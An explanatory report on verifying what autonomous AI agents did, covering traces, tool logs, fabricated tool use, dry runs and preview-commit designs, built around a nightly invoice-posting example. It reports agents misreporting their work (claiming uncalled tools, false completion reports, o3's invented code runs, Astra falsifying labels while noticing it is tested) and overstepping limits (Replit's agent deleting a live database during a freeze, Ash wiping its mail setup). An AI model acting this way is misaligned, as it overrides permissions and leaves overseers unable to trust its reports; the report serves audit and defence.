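# Verifying what an autonomous AI agent did: dry runs, tool-call logs and source citations

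## What an agent's trace is and what an audit asks of it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model picks an action, sees the result and picks the next one, and no person approves each step. Agents now fix bugs in large codebases, operate websites and look after servers, and some work overnight while nobody is watching. Afterwards, somebody reads the agent's short closing message and has to decide whether to believe it. Auditing the run means checking that message against whatever else the run left behind, which ordinarily includes a log of the agent's actions and the files or database rows it changed.

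### The loop

A language model can only write text, so another program has to carry out actions such as posting an invoice or sending an email. *How tool use works*, from Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract. The agent's operator specifies the available operations, called tools, and the form of input each one takes. The model responds to a prompt with either a final message or one or more tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and supply its arguments. The operator's software runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. A run can also stop because the model refuses to continue or reaches a length limit, so the end of the loop doesn't prove that the job was finished.

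The software around the model is called the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as whatever decides what the model sees, which tools it may call, how the agent recovers from failures and when it may stop. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) use the word for all code that runs between model calls, where they say audit evidence is "produced or lost". The harness also affects behaviour a lot. In tests they cite, coding harnesses running the same model differed by up to a factor of forty in the amount of text they processed per solved task.

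Take a company whose agent posts supplier invoices to the ledger every night. One tool call and its result might look like this:

```json
{ "type": "function_call", "time": "02:14:07", "call_id": "call_0112",
  "name": "post_invoice",
  "arguments": { "invoice_id": "INV-07", "amount": 1180.00,
                 "currency": "USD", "rate": 0.86 } }

{ "type": "function_call_output", "time": "02:14:08", "call_id": "call_0112",
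  "output": { "status": "posted", "entry_id": "L-90214",
              "amount_eur": 1014.80 } }
```

The layout follows the one Bolin (2026) gives for OpenAI's coding agent Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, with clock times added. The model wrote the tool name and arguments in the first item. The harness wrote the second item, copying in whatever the ledger software returned, and the shared `call_id` links the two. An auditor cares most about the second item, because a model can write "invoice posted" in its final message even if the harness never ran a call. Gurram (2026) counted cases of this kind, called fabricated tool use, across 13 agents in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*.

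### What goes into a trace

The trace of a run consists of all such items in order, with the prompts before them and the final message after. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, defines it as the complete record, including reasoning and intermediate results. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the subject, adds the documents an agent retrieves, its reads and writes to memory, and the messages agents send each other.

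Real traces are often incomplete, and long runs are one reason. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items when the conversation passes a set length. According to Bolin, that list includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation but that the user cannot read. The record also stores the model's reasoning as a readable summary beside an encrypted block. An auditor who has only the shortened history cannot see the early tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the harness to keep the full transcript outside the prompt and to log a pointer to it each time it shortens the history.

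Recording can also miss some of what an agent does. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) describe a recorder they built that attaches to Codex through hooks, small programs that the harness triggers at set moments, such as before and after a tool call. They warn that hooks may not catch every way the agent can use a tool, so their recorder also copies the session transcript and treats that copy as the authoritative record.

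Even in a good trace, some connections are better supported than others. The harness can directly record that a call returned a particular output. A person or another model judges afterwards whether that output changed the agent's next decision, and testing this properly takes something like a rerun with the output removed. A citation, or a reason the agent gives for what it did, is only the agent's own declaration. Wang and colleagues rate declarations as the weakest of these three kinds of connection, since a model may cite a passage it did not use. They put the model's written reasoning in the same class because it is also text the model produced.

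### Who writes the evidence, and who could change it

The trace is one of five things an auditor may hold.

| Evidence | Who writes it | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | The model, in its closing message or summary | The model can write anything here, and anyone who passes the message on can edit it |
| The trace | The harness | The operator, anyone who takes control of the harness, and the agent itself if it can write to the place where the trace sits |
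| The tool provider's own log | The company that runs the tool | That company, and normally neither the agent nor its operator |
| The state of the system of record (the ledger, mail server or code repository) | That system's software, at the request of anyone with write access | Anyone with write access, usually including the agent |
| The cited sources | Their authors and publishers | The publishers, who can edit or withdraw a page after the agent has read it |

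Every Codex turn ends with a report, such as Bolin's example "I added the architecture.md you asked for", but the main product is often the code that changed on the user's machine. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

The reliability of a trace depends largely on where the harness stores it. Shah and Kathrotia assume that the model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they have harness code write each entry to a store the agent cannot modify. They do not address an operator who rewrites that store. Their approach is reasonable for a company that wants to know what its own agent did, but it does not help a customer or regulator who suspects the company. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signing or other protection against tampering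 in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed. They conclude that a trace is only as trustworthy as the party holding it.

A tool provider's log is often an independent check on an agent's trace, but not when the same company supplies both the model and the log. Anthropic, for example, runs some tools on its own servers, including web search and code execution. One request from the operator may trigger several searches there before any reply arrives, and the operator's harness then receives a list of what ran and what it returned. For those calls, the operator's trace is a copy of Anthropic's record.

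The ledger shows whether a posting took effect, but its entries can change afterward. An agent that posts invoices needs permission to write to the ledger, and if that permission is broad enough, the agent may be able to change the entries an auditor would check its report against. An accountant who later corrects an entry also alters the evidence of what happened.

### The audit questions

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor must establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Judgments about compliance and responsibility depend on the facts, and for an unattended run, establishing the facts means answering four questions: whether the call happened, whether it had the effect the agent reported, whether the record is complete and unaltered, and whether the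 evidence supports the claim. Gurram's automatic checker for simulated tasks passes a run only if the right tools ran with the right arguments, any writes left the right state behind, and the values in the answer match what the tools returned. This test covers three of the four questions but does not check whether the record is complete and unaltered.

Nian and colleagues distinguish a call that merely appears in the log from one that an auditor can reconstruct. For example, if the log records a database query without its arguments or the data it returned, the auditor learns only that the agent queried the database. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. If a rule requires prior approval for payments, an auditor can't check compliance from a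 log with no approval field. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that found such gaps in existing agent records. Researchers replayed the records through an automatic rule checker and found that they rarely included approvals and never included times.

A call can also run and do something other than its reply suggests. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put this formally. Let S be the state of the world before the call, S′ the state after it, and r the response that the agent receives. A tool is atomic if the response faithfully encodes the change:

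r ≡ (S → S′)

Agent software mostly assumes that tools are atomic, but real services routinely break this assumption. A request can time out after the server has carried it out. A saved change may not be visible right away, so an immediate check can miss it. A compound operation can partly fail and still return a success code, and another process may have changed the record since the agent last read it.

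The agent sees only r, so Mansoor and colleagues define success by a condition on S′. For posting an invoice the condition is:

C(S′) = [the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number is the one requested] ∧ [its amount is the one requested]

They then ran agents in a simulator that injected faults. An agent that retried failed calls without checking first duplicated side effects in 32% of invoice runs at the lowest fault level and 76% at the highest, yet its task success rate stayed between 96 and 100%. The success condition, as written, requires only that a correct row exist, so two correct rows also satisfy it. The experiment was small, with 25 runs per setting and one lightweight model whose prompt ordered it to retry without checking. The percentages therefore don't show how often agents double-post in real companies, but the success condition would fail to detect duplicates at any rate.

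A log has integrity if nobody has altered an entry since the harness wrote it, and it is complete if no entry is missing. A log can have integrity and still be incomplete, for instance if an attacker steers the agent onto a route that the harness does not log, which Shah and Kathrotia list as an open problem. If a log contains no approval step, it is hard to tell whether nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues think that harnesses may have to mark explicitly where each phase of a run begins and ends before an auditor can distinguish the two cases, and they also leave this problem open.

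Wang and colleagues distinguish support, a relation between what a source contains and what a claim asserts, from influence. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. So even a complete, unaltered trace may prove that the agent retrieved a page before making a claim without showing whether the page supports it. Someone has to read the page to find out. Kim and colleagues observe that human reviewers tend to work backwards from the claim to the file or output that should contain the evidence, then to the action that produced it and any check that validated it. A chronological log suits this poorly, and the longer the run, the more the reviewer has to piece together by hand.

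### Forty invoices

The company asks its nightly agent to post 40 supplier invoices, convert the foreign amounts into euros and email a summary to the finance team. One morning the team reads in the summary that the agent posted 40 invoices using the central bank's exchange rate.

Thirty-eight of them went through normally. The ledger also saved invoice 23, but its reply did not reach the harness within the time limit, so the agent saw an error and posted the invoice again. The agent never posted invoice 31, so the trace contains no posting call for it. The trace therefore contains 40 posting calls (38, plus two for invoice 23), the ledger has 40 entries, and the summary also gives 40. But the ledger holds only 39 distinct invoices, so the supplier for invoice 23 could be paid twice and the supplier for invoice 31 could go unpaid.

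The agent took the exchange rate from a search snippet, the line or two of text that a search engine shows under a link, and never opened the central bank's page.

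## What agents say they did, compared with what they did

The summary that the finance team read lists invoice 31 as posted, but the trace contains no posting call for it. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, classifies this error as an action hallucination, in which the agent claims an action that does not appear in the trace. It uses the term outcome hallucination for cases where an agent claims success but the evidence shows that the task is unfinished. Searching the trace reveals the first kind of error, but the second may be visible only in the ledger.

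### Counting results that no tool returned

Gurram's count of fabricated tool use covers the most clear-cut cases. The 13 agents had tasks such as looking up a forecast, creating a calendar event, checking two drugs for an interaction or ordering a product. The tools were small simulators, and most always gave the same output for the same input, so Gurram could recompute what each call should have returned. The fabrication figures come from 50 or 200 runs per model. Because Gurram was also studying how errors spread, the harness replaced one argument of the first tool call in these runs with a wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. This has little bearing on fabrication, since the harness had nothing to replace when an agent made no tool call.

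A run counts as fabricated if the agent got no output from any tool but its final answer still states a result or a completed action that would have required a tool. Refusals, empty answers, statements of intent and bare placeholders do not count. Fabrication rates under this rule range from 0 to 42.5%. The table shows eight of the 13 models, and its last column gives an AI judge's (GPT-4.1-mini) verdicts on the same runs.

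| Model | Runs | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated, by the rule | Fabricated, by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 37% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 5% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 200 | 59.5% | 18% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 61% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 40% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 85% | 11% | 14% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 88% | 8% | 8% |
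| GPT-4o | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The rule's rates are lower bounds. Gurram compared them with the judge's verdicts on all 734 runs without a tool call. The judge agreed with 96.4% of the rule's fabrication findings, but the rule caught only about two thirds of the fabrications the judge found (73% excluding answers that contain only placeholders). Nobody has yet labelled these runs by hand, so the judge's higher figures are provisional.

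Another limit is that the definition covers only runs in which no tool returned anything. It excludes an agent that makes one real call and invents the result of the next, and it would exclude the invoice agent.

The top of the range also calls for some caution because Gurram had only the final answers and the number of steps for Hermes and the other open-weight models. Their full step logs no longer existed. The 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash is the firmer of the two high figures because it is based on complete logs.

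### How the harness dropped the call

Most of these fabrications began with a model that did ask for a tool. Gurram's harness had the model write its requests as ordinary text, and a run could go wrong in four steps:

1. The model writes a line that names a tool and its arguments.
2. Nothing halts it there. Gurram had set no stop sequence, which is a string that makes text generation end, so the model keeps writing.
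3. The model writes a final answer, complete with a plausible result for the tool it has just requested.
4. The parser, the part of the harness that reads the model's text, gives priority to a final answer. It ends the run, and the harness never executes the request.

The proprietary models produced 469 runs without a tool call, and in 462 of them the request and the final answer were in the same piece of text. If the invoice agent ran in a similar harness, it could send its last posting request of the night together with its closing summary. The summary's count would then include an invoice that the harness never posted.

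An operator can remedy this with little effort by adding a stop sequence after the request, or by having the harness reject any final answer that follows an unexecuted request. Native function calling, the interface in the invoice example, also helps. With it, Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 93.5% of runs, compared with 61% in Gurram's harness.

Models still differ in what they do when a call is missing. According to the judge's verdicts, GPT-4.1-mini rarely ended a run without a call, but it fabricated a result in 28 of the 30 runs where it did. GPT-4o-mini ended 120 runs without a call and fabricated a result in only 29 of them. The fabrication rate therefore depends on both the model and the harness. A company that keeps its model but updates its harness may get a different rate, and a published figure for the model alone would not reflect that change.

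An agent that rarely calls tools can seem to resist corrupted arguments, because there is almost nothing to corrupt. This happened in Gurram's earlier analysis, where Gemini-2.0-Flash made hardly any tool calls and seemed to resist 95% of the corrupted arguments.

Gurram ran a small pilot to test whether the simulated tools encouraged fabrication. Four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. They fabricated in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference too small to attribute the fabrication to the simulated tools. However, the pilot used different tasks from the main study and tested only OpenAI models.

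The study has a single author and used a single harness, which gave the models unusually little help. It provided the names of the tools but not the arguments they take. When Gurram supplied that information in a rerun, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Gurram has also withdrawn several claims from earlier versions of the paper. The models are all out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence of how an agent that a company would deploy today would perform. The mechanism is the more durable finding, because an operator can test any harness for it by checking what happens when a request and a final answer arrive together.

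### False claims by newer models

Tool calls dropped by a parser don't explain every false claim an agent makes about its actions. In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 repeatedly told users it had run code, occasionally on a laptop of its own. The model had no tool for running code in those tests, so there was no call to drop. When a user pointed out that the supposed output was wrong, o3 often made up an excuse, such as a slip in copying the number.

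A tool can also run and return nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests what models report when this happens. Each question requires an exact value that the model can get only by calling a tool, and the researchers return a reply that doesn't contain it or anything else usable. A judge that can see the reply then separates honest reports of the failure from invented values, with further categories for hedged answers and unfaithful refusals. Earlier tests of tool use gave an honest failure report and an invented value the same mark, since neither contains the right answer. Gurram's rule would not catch the invented values either, because the call did run, so the auditor has to compare the reported value with the tool's reply.

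OpenAI runs a simpler test of this kind on its own models. It gives the model a task that normally requires a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts a failure if the final message does not say that the model could not search. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, failed 1.6% of the time. The size of this improvement within one generation depends on the details of the test. In the slightly different version that OpenAI ran for the launch, the older model's failure rate was ten times the newer one's, rather than nearly fifty times. A model can also fail without claiming to have searched, by answering from memory and leaving the reader to assume that it did.

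A second OpenAI test is closer to the invoice problem. It uses coding tasks and counts misleading statements in the final response, including false reports of completed actions, verification and work still running in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. In the updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol made them nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, its direct successor. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out the standing instructions that its products use to discourage it, so false reports should be less common in those products than in the test.

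To approximate ordinary use, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both models regenerate the final turn while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's turns and 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI names overclaiming success as a typical minor case, but the monitor tracks 11 categories of misbehaviour, so these figures cover more than false claims of completion. They still suggest that small misstatements are far more common than the dramatic incidents.

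It is unclear how much of the improvement is real, because the newer model more often recognises when it is being tested. Apollo Research, which examined Astra for OpenAI as an outside group, found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions are not substantial evidence either way. Two weeks after the card came out, OpenAI also disclosed further cases of models fabricating information (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). Astra has since been followed by a newer model, whose card the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

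Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.8, since replaced by newer models, would report failures in work that was already finished. It gave the model the transcript of a completed coding session and used an open-ended prompt to ask for a summary. The transcript was seeded with failures a user would probably miss, such as tests that did not pass and features that nobody built. Opus 4.8 left the failures out 3.7% of the time. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, read the system card containing this result as showing better honesty in all areas, especially agentic work.

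The design is useful to auditors because the model had all the information it needed to report truthfully. But in all of these tests except Apollo's, the companies chose the tasks and scored the results. Even a 3.7% rate would mean about one misleading report a month from an agent that ran every night and had something to hide each time. Most nights it would have nothing to hide, so readers would get used to trusting its summaries.

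### Reports from live systems

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test in which a group of agents had their own email accounts, file storage and nearly unrestricted control of their machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. In several cases, an agent reported that a task was complete when the state of the system contradicted the report.

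The clearest case involved an agent called Ash. A researcher who was not its owner sent it a made-up password to keep secret, and later asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting an email. After some discussion and two confirmations from the researcher, it wiped the email setup on its own machine, which only cut off its access to the mailbox, and reported that the secret was gone. The owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.

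A check for fabricated tool use would have passed Ash, since the reset did happen. Ash was wrong about what the reset could achieve, and finding that error required looking at the provider's copy. In another of the team's experiments, a researcher asked Ash to update a file and watch it for changes. Ash started two background scripts with no instruction to stop and announced that the setup was complete. That report was accurate but incomplete, and the owner was left with two programs running indefinitely on his server.

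These cases show that such failures happen outside benchmarks, but not how often. The researchers were looking for breakdowns, and they did not follow the security advice that comes with OpenClaw, the open-source software the agents ran on.

The best-known false report in the opposite direction came from Replit's coding agent, which builds and runs software for the company's customers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying it out, said that the agent had deleted his live database during a freeze he had imposed on all changes. When he asked, the agent admitted the deletion but told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function and got the data back. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion and apologised, but the account of what the agent said comes mainly from Lemkin's own posts. Ash had said that data was gone when it was still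 there, and in both cases the person who checked the system itself got the right answer.

AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* draws on a long-running public experiment in which 16 models worked for dozens to hundreds of hours each. It found many self-serving falsehoods, but no case in which a model's written reasoning stated an intention to lie and the model then did so. That does not prove the agents acted in good faith, but an auditor does not need to settle whether they lied deliberately, because the supplier of invoice 31 goes unpaid either way.

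### Asking the agent for a list

Suppose the finance team doubts the summary and asks the agent to list every posting it made, with times. The model writes this list the same way it wrote the summary, from whatever the conversation still contains, and the harness does not check it against its own records. If the tool calls are still in the conversation, the model can copy them out, and the list may well be correct. If the harness has shortened the history, as Codex does on long runs, some calls may be missing, and the model can fill the gaps with plausible entries. The team has to open the log to tell whether the list is accurate, which makes the list unnecessary.

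Transluce suspected that o3's fabrications had a similar cause. The model no longer had access to its reasoning from earlier turns, so it had to answer without it when a user asked how it had obtained a number.

An agent can give an incomplete answer even when it makes an honest attempt. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher asked an agent called Jarvis for all the emails it had received in the last 12 hours. Jarvis listed six, but when asked to cross-check, it produced a complete list of 18 email conversations. Asking again worked in that case, but the first list had looked plausible, and only a comparison with the mailbox could show that the second was better.

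An agent's list of its own calls can be false even when the agent really did the work. *How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?*, a post on the personal blog wshoffner.dev, describes an experiment that sent 78 agents to find and use a text-formatting tool on a company's website and told them to report every request they made. One successful agent listed a single request, which was impossible because it had to find the tool's address before it could use it. The author could tell that the success was real only because the website signed each of its replies. A team that rejected the work because of the false list would have been wrong. One person ran the test on one website, so it does not show how often agents misreport their requests.

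Asking an agent about its work can also lead it to repeat a false report. In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked about the work afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or withheld the correction.

The finance team needs a list that the model has no part in writing, such as an export of the posting calls directly from the harness's store. If the agent runs the export and describes the contents, the team is again relying on the agent's report.

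## How a dry run is built

An export from the harness's log comes too late to stop a double payment for invoice 23. The company could have looked for mistakes earlier by doing a dry run of a night's work. In a dry run, the agent chooses its actions as usual, but the harness doesn't carry out the ones with outside effects. A reviewer then reads the dry run's log.

### Dry runs in ordinary software

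The file-copying program rsync can delete destination files that are missing from the source. A wrong setting can wipe out a lot of data, so its manual recommends first running the command with `--dry-run`, which lists the deletions without making them. The itemised list should exactly match the one from a later real run, and the developers treat any difference as a bug unless deliberate trickery or a system failure caused it.

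Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, sets up servers and other infrastructure to match a written configuration. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the plan step reads the current state of the infrastructure, compares it with the configuration and lists the changes needed to make them match. Terraform makes these changes only when someone applies the plan.

Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines, originally had a dry run that ran entirely on the user's computer. It missed every check that only the server makes and couldn't show the default values the server fills in. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes a replacement in which the server takes the request through every stage except storage and returns the object it would have saved. This dry run still tests only what happens on the server. With Knative, an add-on for running web services,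 it starts no programs and contacts no external systems, so a request can pass and still fail later.

All three programs can work out their changes from a configuration or a set of files before they change anything. An agent can't, because it picks its third action after reading the result of its second. If the harness withholds the second action, it has to give the model a substitute result, and the rest of the run depends on that substitute. If it is "posted", the agent goes on to the next invoice. If it is an error, the agent may retry or look for another route. The model may also choose differently given the same inputs. Each dry run is therefore one sample of what the agent might do, and a clean one doesn't guarantee a clean live run.

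### What the agent gets back

The simplest design intercepts each call and returns a placeholder. ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* describes this mode in a software library that wraps an agent's tools. A request to delete record 123 returns only a marker that this is a dry run, the name of the tool and the arguments the agent supplied. The library still checks the call against the operator's rules and records the decision. One setting turns the mode on, but it intercepts reads as well as writes (calls that change something), so if the invoice agent requested the open invoices, it would get back its own request instead of the invoices.

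If a dry run blocks writes but lets reads through, the agent may see that its actions had no effect. Suppose it posts an invoice, receives a placeholder and then checks the real ledger, which has no entry. A careful agent may decide that the posting failed and try again, so the log shows a loop that would not occur in a live run. The model can also tell from the placeholder's marker that it is in a test.

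Stubs built from a tool's schema, the formal description of its inputs and outputs, give more natural replies. Such a stub can reject a call with a missing argument, or return "posted" with an invented entry number in the right field. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use personal applications such as calendars, uses a language model to write these stubs as small Python programs, based on the schema and a pool of logged calls, including failed ones. Each program keeps track of what exists, so it can refuse to add an event to a calendar that doesn't exist. If an agent posted an invoice to a ledger stub built this way, it would find the invoice when it looked for it later.

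The log of such a rehearsal holds each call, the invented reply and the changes to the stub's own records. Somebody has to build and check a program for every tool, but after that the runs take few resources and are easy to repeat. The main weakness is that the programs tend to reproduce only the failures in the pool. If nobody had logged a timeout like the one on invoice 23, the stub would probably never produce one, and the rehearsal would not reveal the agent's habit of posting again.

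A language model can also write each tool's reply during the run. In 2023, Ruan and colleagues built ToolEmu, which used GPT-4 to imitate 36 sets of tools in 144 test cases. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which reused the framework, describes instructions that were harmless but left out important safety constraints. An adversarial version of the emulator also set up situations in which a careless assumption would do damage, so ToolEmu was a stress test rather than a simulation of ordinary use.

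*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, reports testing times of about 15 minutes with the emulator and about 8 hours without it. It puts ToolEmu's false positive rate at 31.2%, so nearly a third of the failures it found would not have been genuine. That figure doesn't measure how many real failures the emulator missed. GPT-4 is long out of date, but commercial products now use the method.

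UiPath's *Configuring simulations for agent tools* describes a preview feature in which the developer supplies example inputs and outputs and a model writes the tool's replies in the same format. The developer can simulate some tools and call others for real. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) applied the method to 281 tools from a company's production catalogue. The live tools limited the number of requests, often had no separate test version, and could have changed real customers' data. The model fitted its replies to a scenario, so the same tool could return different records in different tests.

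In this design, the agent sees realistic text, and the log records that text next to the call. The operator pays for an extra model response at every step, though a small model may be enough. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) used a free model with 8 billion parameters. Its prompt requires it to check that the call is well formed and names an existing tool before inventing a result. The prompt also includes the history of the run, without which the model could give the same invoice different totals in different replies.

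Replaying recorded cases reduces how much the harness has to make up. The company could give its agent last month's invoices, answer its reads from that month's records and stub the postings. Clerks have already posted those invoices, so the reviewer can compare the agent's entries with correct ones. This works well as long as the agent requests only data that is in the records. When it requests anything else, the harness again needs a way to make up an answer.

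Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tackled that problem at OpenAI with about 120,000 recorded sessions in which staff used Codex. GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each session, and GPT-5.4 wrote the results of its tool calls. The simulating model had four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any outage that occurred at the time
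- a copy of the codebase as it stood then, in which the simulator could actually run commands
- a database of calls and replies from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed another instance of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same turn in random order and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might still tell the two versions apart. They were also limited to sessions for which they had the full state of the code, and many operators don't store comparable data.

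If a dry run uses a full copy of the environment, most results don't have to be invented. *SABER* (2026) tests coding agents in a container, which is an isolated environment with its own files, and gives it no network access. The agent's commands actually run, and the agent sees their output. The harness records each command and the changes it made to the files. In one of the benchmark's examples, the agent can clean up a workspace with either of two plausible tools. One moves some files and the other deletes a shared cache, and the recorded changes make the difference obvious.

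Copies are expensive to set up and keep current. The invoice agent would need a second ledger with realistic data, and the company would have to protect the supplier details in it. The company can't copy the bank or the suppliers' mail servers, so it would still need stubs for those. Of the 40 benchmarks in the survey, 34 use simpler sandboxes, four use containers with real tools, and one runs against live systems.

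Some researchers have tested agents on live systems and relied on a monitor to stop them in time. This is a supervised live run, because any action the monitor misses has real effects. In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) had a language model score each internet or file action of the early agent AutoGPT before the harness executed it, and end the test if the score was too low. On test data that mixed ordinary outputs with bad ones the researchers had made up, the monitor caught 98.3% of the bad ones, and about one in six of its alarms was false.

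### Preview and commit

The operator can also build the dry run into a tool, so that live runs include a preview too. Instead of one `post_invoice` tool, the agent gets two. `preview_invoice` works out the ledger entry and returns it with a token, a string of characters that identifies the change. `commit_invoice` accepts the token and saves the entry. A person or an automatic rule can check the entry between the two calls.

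The commit tool shouldn't accept the amount and supplier a second time. If it did, the agent could preview a payment of $1,180, get approval and then commit $11,800 because it miscopied the amount or was misled by an instruction hidden in an invoice. When the tool receives a token instead, it looks up the stored change and saves that. Terraform works the same way. When an operator applies a saved plan, Terraform makes only the changes listed in it, according to HashiCorp.

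The ledger may also change between preview and commit, for example if a clerk posts the same invoice by hand. The token should therefore record which version of the data the preview used, and the commit should go through only if

commit allowed = [the token is genuine] ∧ [nobody has used it] ∧ [version now = version at preview]

Terraform checks that a saved plan is still current before applying it, as a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains. Each snapshot of the infrastructure's state has an identifier shared by the whole series of snapshots and a serial number that increases with each new one. The saved plan contains both values, and Terraform applies the plan only if both match the latest snapshot. Kubernetes keeps a version for each object and returns a conflict error if an update specifies an old version.

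For a ledger, it is better to give each record its own version. With a single version for the whole ledger, posting the first invoice would invalidate the previews of the other 39. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale*, a user found that the broader check was so strict that Terraform wouldn't even display a plan it was in the middle of applying. The token should also leave out values that the server generates when it saves. In a Kubernetes dry run, for instance, creation times and unique identifiers will usually differ from those in the real request.

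A single-use token would have helped with invoice 23. When the first reply didn't arrive, the agent would have sent the same token again, and the tool could have reported that the entry already existed. If the agent had started over with a new preview, though, the protection would have depended on the preview tool checking for an existing entry with that invoice number.

### Policy dry runs let every call through

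Some products use "dry run" to mean a test of the operator's rules during which the agent's actions are real. PolicyLayer's *What is a Policy Dry Run?* defines it as checking every tool call against the rules and logging the verdict, then letting the call proceed regardless of the verdict. Istio, which manages traffic between networked programs, uses the term in the same sense for its access rules.

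AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls this mode LOG_ONLY, which is a clearer name. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, a rule in this mode has no effect on requests, but the system counts how many decisions the rule would have changed. If the count stays at zero for long enough, the operator can expect that enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. AWS also has a LOG_ONLY setting for the whole set of rules, which stops the system from acting on any of them. An operator who chooses that setting to try out a new rule also disables the existing protections.

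The dry-run setting blocks every call in ai-tool-guard but lets every call through in PolicyLayer. An operator who confuses the two meanings could start what they think is a rehearsal and post 40 real invoices. The safest way to find out what a product's setting does is to have the agent make one harmless change to a test record, then check the system for that change.

The ai-tool-guard library also has a function that checks a recorded list of calls against a set of rules without running an agent. An operator can use it to see which past calls a new rule would have blocked, but it can't show how the agent would have reacted to being blocked.

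### A wrapper that blocks writes by default

The invoice company could build its own rehearsal from stubs and real reads, with a wrapper like this between the model and the tools:

```
READS   = {list_invoices, read_invoice, list_suppliers, get_entry, web_search}
STUBS   = {post_invoice, insert_row, send_email}
pending = []                     # writes the agent believes it has made

function rehearse(call):
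    if call.tool in READS and fits_schema(call):
        result  = run(call, credentials = READ_ONLY)
        result  = add_pending(result, pending)
        outcome = "ran"
    else if call.tool in STUBS and fits_schema(call):
        result  = made_up_reply(call)
        pending.append(call)
        outcome = "stubbed"
    else:                        # unknown tool, shell command, malformed call
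        result  = error("tool unavailable")
        outcome = "blocked"
    log("REHEARSAL", call, result, outcome)
    return result
```

The final branch matters most, because it catches any tool that isn't on a list. A list of forbidden tools would let through any tool added to the agent after the list was written. ai-tool-guard offers a read-only policy that works on the same principle, allowing only listed tools. Its defaults are looser, because the library treats unclassified tools as low risk and its preset policy allows low-risk tools.

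The wrapper blocks all shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system, because a command's name doesn't reliably show what it will do. `cat` normally displays a file, but `cat` followed by `>` and a file name overwrites that file. A script can do anything the user running it can do. If the agent needs a shell, the operator should run it in an isolated copy, as *SABER* does.

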